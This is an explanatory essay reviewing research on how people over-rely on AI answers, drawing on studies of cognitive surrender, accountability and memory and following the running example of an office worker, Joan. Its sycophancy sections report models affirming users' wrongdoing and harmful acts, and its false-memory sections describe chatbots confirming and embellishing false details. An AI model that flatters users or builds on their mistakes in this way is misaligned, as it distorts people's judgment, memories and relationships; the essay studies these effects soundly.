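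Answering may have been a reasonable choice. The payment rule made it worthwhile for anyone more than 50% likely to be right. Participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and they got no feedback on its accuracy. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried three leading models, GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the others, so someone used to such a model could reasonably have expected a correct answer.

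Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the results can't reflect sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but that follows only if participants could have known it was. The experiments show that people treated an invented answer much as they would have treated a real one. How often people would say "I don't know" with an AI that is usually right can't be determined from these experiments, and the researchers leave that question open.

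### Errors in everyday tasks

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to what people usually ask an assistant to do than puzzles and film trivia. They had 77 people work with a chatbot set up to make mistakes. Participants ranked 15 items by usefulness for survival on the Moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word scientific article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's summary contained 11 planted errors, and its travel suggestions contained 20. The researchers had instructed it to stand by these errors if anyone objected.

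The summary task resembles Joan's situation because the participants had the original text in front of them. In the article, for instance, sneezing flushes out particulates, but in the chatbot's summary it flushes out cells. Participants could have found this mistake by comparing the two passages.

The researchers recorded people's clicks, scrolling and typing to compare those who kept many errors with those who kept few. People who kept few errors often read through the article before turning to the chatbot. They edited the text they pasted, or wrote most of the summary themselves and borrowed a few sentences. Those who kept many errors tended to copy large blocks of text with little editing. During busy stretches of the travel task, they copied and pasted five or six times a minute, compared with one to three times for those who kept few errors.

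Some people noticed a problem and accepted the answer anyway. In the survival task, nine participants paused for a long time and then questioned the chatbot, with objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?" They still ended up with rankings close to the chatbot's. One participant said they had discussed their disagreement with it, "and it convinced me." Asking an assistant to defend its own answer is a weak check because it can produce a plausible defence of a mistake.

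These patterns don't prove that reading first or editing more prevents errors, because careful people may do both and also catch more mistakes. The study may also have encouraged copying, because Liu and colleagues told participants to use the chatbot and set time limits that made it hard to finish without it.

People can also be misled by an AI that is mostly accurate. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed people ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines. ChatGPT correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but its verdicts did not make people better overall at telling true headlines from false ones, whereas fact-checks written by people did. When ChatGPT wrongly labeled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. When it gave an unsure verdict on a false headline, they believed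 the headline more.

Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, asked whether people follow advice simply because it comes from an AI. In their paid experiment, participants who knew the advice came from an AI followed it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often led to worse outcomes for them, and also affected other people.

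### Do these rates apply outside the laboratory?

The AI systems in these experiments were wrong far more often than assistants usually are. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and the film model was nearly always wrong. How often people follow wrong answers is a poor guide to the total harm unless we also know how often the AI gives wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave's first study allows a rough calculation. If the chatbot is right with probability a, and people behave as they did in the study, then

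people's accuracy = 71.0% × a + 31.5% × (1 − a)

People would get more puzzles right with the chatbot than the 45.8% they got alone if it were right more than about 36% of the time. If it were right 91% of the time, as Google's overviews were in Oumi's February test, people would get about 67% of the puzzles right. The chatbot's wrong answers would lower their score by 1.3 percentage points, and its right answers would raise it by 22.9.

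Someone who copied every AI answer would score 91%. At that level of accuracy, people would lose much more by not opening the chat or by rejecting its answers than by trusting it too much. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational" and may be the best choice when the AI is statistically better than the person.

The calculation assumes that people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way. They might well check it less, and then each remaining error would do more damage. An AI that is accurate on average can also be wrong most of the time on one kind of question, as the film questions show.

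A long series of similar tasks may make people careless in a way that a single important question would not. This is a fair concern about Skitka's flight simulation, which had 100 events, but the 2026 experiments were short, with seven puzzles, six film questions or five conversations. Boredom can hardly explain the results from each person's first conversation with the AI, which Jones and colleagues looked at separately. When the person had been right and the AI argued for the wrong answer, 60% gave up their answer.

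Laboratory rules may also have made people easier to mislead by keeping them from checking the AI's answers. Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants the same. In everyday life, Joan can ring Peter or open the museum's website. How much this lowers the rate depends on how often people check, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link even when one was in front of them.

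The stakes were also small. A student loses nothing by abandoning a belief about billiard balls, and might defend a belief about a friend or an illness more firmly. The payments of 10 or 20 cents in these experiments are only weak evidence about whether higher stakes make people hold firmer, because a friendship matters far more than that.

### Is cognitive surrender anything new?

Shaw and Nave see their results as evidence that how people think is changing. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Shaw and Nave add System 3, the artificial reasoning that a person can call on from outside the brain. They describe surrender as a broad tendency to stop reasoning and depend on the AI. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a task but keeps control of it, as with a calculator, and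 from automation bias, which they regard as a matter of specific errors.

Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, reply that cognitive surrender is ordinary deference, like accepting a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect a confident human adviser who gave the same answers would produce much the same results. If AI is only faster and more available than human advisers, they argue, we don't need a new cognitive system to explain its influence. They also find the theory inconsistent, because people surrender to something outside themselves, while a "system" of thought is supposed to be part of the mind.

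They defend a rival theory that AI increasingly works as a "System 0", which selects and arranges information before a person starts to think, as an AI overview does at the top of a search page. They cite Vicente and Matute (2023), in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with a biased AI and kept making the same errors after they stopped using it. If that happens often, someone can lose a correct view for longer than one consultation. But this could happen without the AI being part of the person's mind, since people also keep habits they learned from a bad teacher.

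Shaw and Nave's measure of surrender gives the critics some support, because it doesn't show how much thought people gave the chatbot's answer. Across the three studies, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they submitted its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender. That would include someone who carefully worked through the bat-and-ball puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw that the chatbot agreed, but not someone who copied a right answer without reading the puzzle.

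People also followed wrong automated advice at high rates before chatbots existed. In Skitka's study, students followed about 65% of the wrong instructions from a simple automated aid. "Automation bias" seems an adequate term for much of what happened in the puzzle studies.

Jones and colleagues came close to testing the claim about human advisers in their last experiment, where some participants talked with another participant who had been told which answer to argue for, and others talked with GPT-5. When the adviser argued for a wrong answer on the final question, 33% of people gave up a correct answer after talking with a human, and 63% did after talking with the AI. The human advisers often knew little about the subject and wrote messages about a quarter as long as the AI's, so a knowledgeable and fluent person might have persuaded as many people as the AI did. The result fits the view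 that people defer to humans and machines for similar reasons, but few people have an expert available to argue with them about every question they ask.

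## What if the user knows the situation at first hand?

In most of the experiments so far, the person and the AI had similar access to the facts. A student, for example, has no more first-hand knowledge of the Earth's smoothness than a chatbot does. But people also ask AI about things they witnessed or felt, such as a quarrel, a meeting or a pain in the chest. Often all the AI's information about what happened comes from the person asking.

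### What the AI can add to the user's account

Suppose Joan and Peter argue at the office, and that evening she asks an assistant whether she was unfair to him. She noticed only part of what happened and has since forgotten some of it. She types some of what she remembers, in words that already contain a judgment, such as "he snapped at me". The assistant fills the gaps with what is typical of office quarrels. If Joan left out that she had interrupted Peter twice, the assistant can't take that into account.

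The assistant can still help her by asking about something she hadn't considered or pointing out a contradiction in her account. With symptoms, general knowledge can matter more than the first-hand view, because a patient knows where it hurts but may not know that a new medicine can cause such pain. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) treat the information an AI adds to what the person already knows as one of the main influences on whether it helps. Here the assistant can add nothing about what happened in the corridor, though it may add something about what such arguments usually mean.

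Joan wrote that Peter snapped, and the assistant replies that his sharp reaction suggests resentment. Because she didn't write that sentence, she can easily mistake it for a second opinion on Peter's tone. But "sharp" only paraphrases her own word "snapped", and she is still the only witness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chats, lists a similar mistake among its warning signs: users treat an interpretation as confirmed fact after an AI has validated it, for example by writing "My apologies were received".

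A careful friend who had heard only one side would often say they couldn't tell. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 replies from GPT, Claude and Gemini to ambiguous social situations, and only nine left the ambiguity open. The others settled on what was happening, what the other person meant or what the user should do next. Those answers may be right, but when an account fits two explanations equally well, a definite answer rests partly on assumption.

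An AI's verdict may favour whoever is asking. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers gave models both sides of everyday disputes, such as one about cleaning up after cooking, and changed only which side they labelled as the user's. For GPT-4.1, the label shifted the model's preference by 9.34 logits on average, enough to turn odds of about 100 to 1 against a position into 100 to 1 in favour. In some disputes, though, the label made the model lean against the user.

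### How often AI takes the user's side

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to affirm the user's position or conduct regardless of its merits. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how common it is and how it affects people in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. Earlier tests mostly checked whether models agreed with false factual claims. This study tested whether models affirmed what the user had done, which can happen even when the model contradicts the user. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, and the AI replies that they did what was right for them, it is disagreeing with the user while affirming what they did.

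The researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, on three sets of messages. The first had 3,027 requests for advice. The second had 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and in every case the forum had decided they were. The third had 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

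On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to be a gap in percentage points, since the human figure for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. On the requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The models affirmed the user in 51% of the Reddit posts and 47% of the harmful acts.

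The last figure sounds worse than it is. For the advice requests and the harmful acts, the researchers counted only replies that clearly affirmed or clearly disapproved. The typical model gave a clear verdict on about 1,400 of the 6,560 harmful acts, so it endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set. But Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so current rates may differ.

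### What affirmation does to people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum, as the person the forum had judged to be wrong. They read a reply that either affirmed or criticized what they had done, and then wrote a message to the other person. The first experiment also varied whether the reply was warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it.

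The third experiment was closer to what Joan does. Its 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. For half of them, the researchers had set the chatbot to affirm the user about as often as commercial systems do, and for the rest they had set it not to. Afterwards, everyone rated how right they thought they had been, how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair things, and how much they trusted the chatbot.

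The table gives the effect of affirmation in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Trust in the adviser's competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | +0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) |
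| Real conflict, live chat | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |

After live chats with the affirming chatbot, people rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right, compared with about 4.2 after chats with the critical one. The affirming chatbot also left them about 10% less willing to repair the conflict and 13% more inclined to use it again. In their messages to the other person, 75% apologized or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after affirmation.

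The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imagined ones, perhaps because people have firmer views about their own quarrels. They were still large for one short conversation. The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no group that got a neutral reply or no reply, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people doubt themselves.

That matters most for the live chats, because nobody had established who was right in them. In the imagined dilemmas, people who felt more in the right had moved away from the forum's verdict, but in the real conflicts some participants may have been right all along, and a critical chatbot may have talked them into an apology they didn't owe. The researchers also measured what people intended to do, so we don't know how many went on to apologize.

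People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply changed their judgment of the conflict just as much. A warm tone made no difference to that judgment. Replies had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective.

Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that participants were poor at judging objectivity, rating the affirming and critical chatbots as equally objective. One reason may be that the models seldom told users outright that they were right. When a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

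### Are people any less flattering?

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment published in *Science* in July 2026, accepted that the experiments establish a causal effect but questioned the comparison with people. According to *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng pointed out that highly rated online comments may not resemble ordinary social life, where people flatter one another too. Meng also warned that a less agreeable AI might seem less empathetic and be less pleasant to use.

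Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human baseline fits, because people use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the conflict because many users expect that kind of neutrality from an AI. Their findings also held when they used crowdworkers' judgments in place of the forum's. They left open whether the gap would be larger or smaller with close friends as the baseline.

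Meng has a good objection to the claim that AI is worse than the people Joan would otherwise ask. Joan's sister might take her side every time. But Joan knows this about her sister and can discount what she says, whereas many participants described the affirming chatbot as fair or honest.

### Why agreement from a flatterer is weak evidence

If an assistant agrees with everyone, its agreement with Joan can't tell her whether she was right, because she would have received it in either case. Most assistants fall short of this extreme, and we can work out how much their agreement is worth:

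odds of being right after agreement = odds before × (share of right users the AI affirms / share of wrong users it affirms)

Suppose Joan thinks there's a 50% chance she was right about the corridor argument. If the assistant affirms 51% of users who are wrong, as the models did with the Reddit posts, and 90% of those who are right, its approval raises that chance to 64%. Even if it affirmed every user who was right, the chance would rise only to 66%. If it affirmed everyone, the chance would stay at 50%.

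Criticism from the same assistant would be much stronger evidence. It criticizes 10% of users who are right and 49% of those who are wrong, so its criticism would lower Joan's chance of being right from 50% to 17%. She might conclude that she should always take an assistant seriously when it contradicts her.

The email thread shows why this would be a mistake. Joan thought Peter was teasing, but the assistant called him hostile. It also treated her as the injured party and suggested that she keep a record. An assistant that favors its user could give this answer whether or not Peter was angry. Joan should count a contradiction as strong evidence only if it goes against her interests as well as her opinion. For example, the assistant might have told her that Peter was being patient about a late budget.

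### Using information that the adviser lacks

Sycophancy aside, people who know something the AI doesn't still have to combine it with the AI's answer. Suppose a baker's software uses sales from past Saturdays to predict that 100 loaves will sell this Saturday. The baker knows that a race will close the street and reduce sales by about 40, and so guesses 60. Averaging the two gives 80, which is 20 too many. The next Saturday, nothing unusual is happening and the software again predicts 100, but the baker has a vague feeling that 120 will sell. Averaging these gives 110, although 100 was the better forecast.

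The baker gave the software the same weight every week, and so followed it too closely the first time and not closely enough the second. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this habit naïve advice weighting, and they tested for it in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. Participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to give the algorithm the same weight whether or not they had such information, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

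In a second experiment, participants could see which facts the algorithm had used, though not how it used them. This let them identify information they had that the algorithm lacked, and their error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, participants were encouraged to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which cut the error by 34%.

*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes, for the same purpose, asking the baker how far the software should adjust its forecast for things it doesn't know about, instead of asking for a sales forecast. The baker would answer "minus 40" before the race and "zero" a week later. The paper proves, for simplified models, that this gives more accurate predictions when people's estimates contain random error. A forecast of total sales includes the baker's errors about everything, even ordinary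 Saturdays, which the software already handles well.

Joan could ask herself the same question about Peter's tone. The lunches where he insulted everyone's spreadsheets are a reason to adjust the assistant's answer, because it doesn't know about them. Her sense that the emails "just seem friendly" is a weaker reason, since it comes from text the assistant also had.

### What radiologists did with a better-informed AI

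Professionals with years of training also find this hard. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI's predictions used only the X-ray. Five experienced chest radiologists set the standard for accuracy, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

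The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the researchers calculated that the best possible combination of the radiologists' estimates and the AI's would have been more accurate still. But seeing the AI's predictions didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their error by 4%.

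On average, the AI predictions made no difference, because the gains and losses cancelled out. The predictions helped when the radiologist was unsure, or when the AI gave a confident prediction that a condition was absent. They did harm when the AI's prediction was uncertain, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgment, and they treated its prediction as independent of theirs even though both came largely from the same X-ray. To illustrate the second error, suppose a patient has a 20% chance of a lung condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises it to 50% by making the odds four times as high. The AI detects the same shadow and also reports 50%. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 50%, but a radiologist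 who treats the AI's prediction as independent multiplies the odds by four again and arrives at 80%.

If the radiologist also underweights the AI, and so only doubles the odds, the result is 67%, which is a smaller error. But suppose the AI has found a different sign that the radiologist missed, which really should make the odds four times as high. The correct answer is then 80%, and the radiologist again stops at 67%. The same habits make the radiologist rely on the AI too much in the first case and too little in the second. According to the researchers' analysis, people who only underweighted the AI would still do better with it than without it, so the harm comes from treating overlapping evidence as separate.

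Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found a similar reluctance to follow AI in a fact-checking experiment. The reluctance came more from people's overconfidence in their own information than from too little confidence in the AI. In both studies, the best arrangement left many cases to the AI alone and gave others to people. In the radiology study, few cases were best handled by a radiologist with AI help.

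That solution suits a hospital with thousands of similar images and a known error rate for each kind. It is little use to Joan, who has only one thread and one person, Peter, to consider. But she can still make the radiologists' mistake of counting the same evidence twice.

### When the conversation changes the memory

Joan's main advantage over the assistant is that she was there, but afterwards she relies on her memory, which talking with an AI can alter. Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent security video of a robbery in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024). Some then answered 25 questions, five of which assumed something false. One of these asked about a camera where the robbers had dropped off their car, though they had arrived on foot.

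A quarter of the participants got these questions on a form, a quarter from a scripted chatbot, and a quarter from a language model that the researchers had told to agree with people's answers. If someone answered yes to the question about the camera, the model confirmed it, elaborated on the car and praised their attention to detail. The remaining quarter got no such questions. All participants then took a memory test and repeated it a week later.

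| Group | False details remembered, same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Agreeing language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot asked the same questions without the praise, so the model's agreement accounts for roughly the difference between 26.8% and 36.4%. After a week, the gap between the model's group and the group with no misleading questions had shrunk from 26 points to 16, because the latter group's memories had become less accurate. An ordinary assistant wouldn't have a list of misleading questions, but it could easily agree with a user's own mistake and build on it.

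Memory of a text can change too. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article, and some then read an AI summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. The group whose chatbot had been set up to slip in false details remembered more of those details as part of the article than any other group did. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, notes that a misleading summary had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect.

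A larger experiment did find that a written AI account can distort memory. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate description of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-written police report about it. Errors in the report made people's memories less accurate and changed how they saw the incident. Actively looking for errors, or watching body-camera footage, largely prevented this.

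Chatbots can also preserve memories. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025), witnesses answered a chatbot's plain questions ten minutes after an event. In an interview a week later, they recalled 57 correct details on average, compared with 38 for people who had not given an early account. An early interview with a person worked about as well. This chatbot supplied no details of its own, so the witnesses were practising their own memories.

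How an assistant conducts the conversation may therefore matter more than whether someone uses one. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary GPT with a version that followed a standard protocol for questioning witnesses. With the protocol, people's sense of how clearly they remembered a robbery video more closely matched their actual recall. Among people using ordinary GPT, those who felt they understood the event clearly were more likely to trust what it wrote. The study had only 28 participants, so these patterns are tentative.

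People also forget which ideas came from an AI. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2026), 184 people developed ideas with and without a chatbot, and a week later they were worse at identifying the source of the ideas when they had used AI. If someone asks Joan next month how Peter behaved in the spring, she may remember him as "hostile" and forget that the word came from a summary.

### Which facts favour Joan, and which the assistant

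Some facts that the assistant had no access to would support Joan's reading of the emails. Besides the teasing over lunch, Peter may have brought her coffee on the morning of the museum remark. She may have worried about his tone before, asked him, and learned that he was joking.

Other facts would support the assistant. It processed all forty emails at once, while Joan read them over several weeks and may not have noticed that Peter's replies were getting shorter or that he had started copying in their manager. She is late with the budget and fond of him, so she has two reasons to prefer the friendly reading. If the assistant can point to emails that show these changes, she can check them herself, and they count as evidence however accurate it generally is about tone.

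What she gave the assistant also matters. If she pasted in the whole thread, it could find something she missed, but if she summarized the thread from memory after a bad afternoon, it had only an account colored by her mood. And if she objects that Peter is only joking and the assistant promptly agrees, she has learned very little about Peter, because it might have agreed even if he were furious.

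## Why do people become defensive when their reliance is challenged?

Suppose Joan tells Ruth over lunch that Peter has been hostile about the budget. Ruth, who also knows Peter, says he was obviously joking. Joan could reread the emails with this in mind. Instead she quotes the museum remark and adds that he has been short with her for weeks, which hadn't occurred to her before she read the summary.

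There seems to be no published experiment in which someone adopts an AI's answer and another person then challenges it. The nearest is *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), in which people making decisions with an AI's recommendation also saw a second opinion from a peer. When the peer disagreed with the AI, people relied on the AI less, whether or not the AI was right. That doesn't sound defensive, but they hadn't yet given their final answer or been asked to defend one. Explanations of Joan's reaction are therefore inferences from research on other situations, such as preparing to argue about politics or admitting to a manager that one used AI.

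### Thinking before and after taking a stand

In the most useful of these studies, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (1989), Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger asked 325 people for their views on four disputed policies, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Participants also wrote down their thoughts about each policy, half of them before marking their position on a scale and half afterwards.

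Some participants learned that everything they wrote would be anonymous. The others expected to explain and justify their opinions to another participant in a taped discussion. Some of them heard that this person was liberal, some heard that the person was conservative, and the rest heard nothing about the person's views.

The researchers then scored the written thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which is how far someone recognizes and connects different sides of a question. A participant who called the death penalty barbaric and couldn't see why anyone found this hard to understand scored 1. One who felt that some crimes deserve it, but worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3.

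| Whom the participant expected to answer to | Wrote thoughts first | Took a position first |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

When people expected to answer to a stranger, they thought in a more complex way if they hadn't yet taken a position, apparently because they looked for objections the stranger might raise. If they had already taken a position, the expectation made their thinking simpler. Tetlock and colleagues call this second effect defensive bolstering, in which people focus on justifying their position because they must answer for it to others.

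All these scores are low, so most people's thoughts were fairly one-sided in every condition. But scores varied little from person to person, so the drop from 1.64 to 1.39 is about three quarters of a standard deviation. The drop for people who expected a conservative partner was smaller and could more easily be due to chance.

Someone who has already repeated an AI's answer is in much the same position as the participants who took a stand first. Joan has told Ruth that Peter is hostile and has sent Peter a cold reply. If the model applies to Joan, she will respond to Ruth's question by looking for reasons she was right.

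Joan's situation differs from the experiment. The participants were defending their own opinions on familiar issues, while Joan took hers from a summary. They also knew before taking a position whether they would have to justify it, but Ruth's challenge takes Joan by surprise. The surprise could make her bolster less, because she has had no time to prepare, or more, because she didn't choose a position she knew she could defend. The experiment also recorded what people thought while they waited for a discussion, not how they behaved once someone disagreed with them.

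### Why the timing of a challenge matters

Having to answer to others may improve people's thinking only if they expect it before they commit themselves. If so, people who know in advance that they must justify their accuracy should follow fewer wrong answers from a machine. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their accuracy followed fewer wrong instructions from an automated aid and missed fewer events that it failed to report.

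A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated military task with the help of an automated aid. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but there was no such difference among students who were accountable for their performance.

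In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, whatever the researchers had told them. Perhaps pilots already feel answerable for a flight, so one more instruction adds little. It is also possible that careful pilots check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case the feeling doesn't cause the extra checking.

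Accountability can also lead people to use more information without making them better at telling which of it is useful. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, asked 160 students to make predictions about a person, such as what grades a student called Robert would get. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied. Others also learned that he played tennis and was cheerful, which is irrelevant to his grades. The irrelevant details made predictions less extreme, especially among people who expected to have to justify them. If Joan had known that she would have to explain her reading of the emails, she would probably have read them more carefully, but she might still have made too much of a curt sign-off.

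*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability usually helps most when people learn of it before deciding and don't know what their audience thinks. Ruth would therefore have done more good by asking "How would you explain that to Peter?" while Joan still had the summary on her screen. After the cold reply, answering the same question means defending something she has already done.

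It would also have helped if Ruth had withheld her opinion at first. In the 1989 experiment, people who hadn't yet taken a position moved toward the views they expected their partner to hold. On a seven-point scale, with higher numbers more liberal, they averaged 5.49 when they expected a liberal and 4.37 when they expected a conservative, compared with 4.80 when they expected nobody. So if Ruth starts by saying Peter was joking, an undecided Joan may agree just because Ruth thinks so. People who had already taken a position showed no clear shift of this kind.

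### What it costs to admit relying on AI

Joan also has to decide whether to tell Ruth where her reading came from. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) ran four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do see them that way.

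In the first experiment described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 497 people imagined using either a generative AI tool or an ordinary dashboard for a task at work. Those who imagined using AI expected their managers and colleagues to find them lazier, less competent and easier to replace. They also said they would be less likely to tell anyone which tool they had used.

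In the second study, 1,215 people read short descriptions of employees who had received help from an AI, help from a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less independent than either of the other groups. Since employees helped by a colleague weren't judged as harshly, the lower ratings seem to come from using AI rather than from needing help.

If Joan defends her reading of Peter as her own, Ruth may conclude that Joan misjudged him. If Joan admits that she got it from a summary, Ruth may also conclude that she let software judge a friend of several years. Ruth may not know that an AI is involved. She will then argue with Joan about Peter's character, when it would be more useful to ask what information the assistant had.

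The penalty depends on who is judging and on the task. In the third experiment, participants acted as hiring managers. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users were more likely to prefer candidates who used it daily. In the fourth, the penalty disappeared for digital tasks that clearly suited AI, such as sending personalized emails, and AI users did slightly better than non-users. Participants knew almost nothing else about the employees, and Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker between people who already work together, as Joan and Ruth do.

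### Explaining a choice that went wrong

It is still unsettled whether Joan is right about Peter. Several studies have looked at what people say and feel once they know that the advice was bad. In *Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025), 245 people imagined being new at a consulting firm and having to write a market analysis with help from either an AI tool or a senior analyst. In the story, the client then complained that the report lacked critical insights.

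People whose character had used AI felt more regret than those whose character had asked an analyst. On a five-point scale, the AI group averaged 4.3 when everyone else at the firm asked an analyst and 3.9 when everyone else used AI. The analyst group averaged about 3.2 in both cases. A bad AI answer seems easier to live with when other people would have relied on it too.

Many participants said they would justify the choice to their manager by saying that they had overestimated the AI or the analyst. Others pointed to their inexperience or said they were still learning. When explaining why they had used AI, participants more often mentioned that it was quick and that they hadn't wanted to bother an expert.

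Few of these answers defend the AI's work. Once a client has rejected a report, there is little point in insisting that it was good, so people explain how they came to make the mistake. People may defend an AI's answer stubbornly mainly when the question is unsettled, such as what Peter meant. The participants were also excusing a choice that the story had made for them, which must be easier than excusing their own.

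An earlier study, *Following wrong suggestions* (Beretta, Zancanaro and Lepri, 2019), suggests that people blame themselves less when bad advice comes from a computer than from a person. It described someone who goes to a shop to buy one phone but buys a worse one on the advice of either a website's algorithm or a clerk. This resembles Joan's case because the buyer gives up a correct view. Participants rated their responsibility for the choice at 6.6 out of 10 after the algorithm's advice and 8.4 after the clerk's. When they imagined looking back a year later, the figures were 6.4 and 8.1.

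This is thin evidence. The researchers recruited 85 people and kept 38 after excluding those who gave inconsistent answers or took too long, although the paper lists 15 women and 36 men, a total of 51. They compared feelings of responsibility, regret, disappointment and guilt at two points in time, and only the second comparison of responsibility was statistically significant.

Later work doesn't settle whether AI makes users feel less responsible for the consequences of decisions. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* refers to growing evidence that it does. But *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people felt they shared responsibility with an AI adviser to the same degree as with a human one.

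In their own experiment, participants could pay to punish real people who had behaved selfishly after getting advice from an AI, advice from a person, or no advice. They punished selfish people less if the advice had encouraged selfishness, whether it came from an AI or a person. But they held people more responsible for following an AI than for following a person. Someone who blames an AI's advice may therefore be spared as much punishment as someone who blames a colleague's, but still be held more responsible. The advice in this experiment concerned selfishness, though, and people may judge an honest mistake more or less harshly.

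### Four explanations of the same behaviour

Joan's reply to Ruth fits at least four explanations. She may want to stay consistent with a view she has already acted on. She may be protecting her reputation. She may have adopted the assistant's confidence along with its answer, and so be surer than she should be. Or she may have good reasons, since Peter may really have been short with her for weeks and the summary may have helped her see it.

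Ruth can't tell from across the lunch table which of these is true. An experimenter could help find out by varying the circumstances of the challenge.

| Explanation | If the challenge is private and anonymous | If she learns that the assistant is poor at judging tone | Are right answers defended more than wrong ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Still defends her view | Finds other reasons for it | No |
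| Reputation | Gives way more easily | Still defends it in front of others | No |
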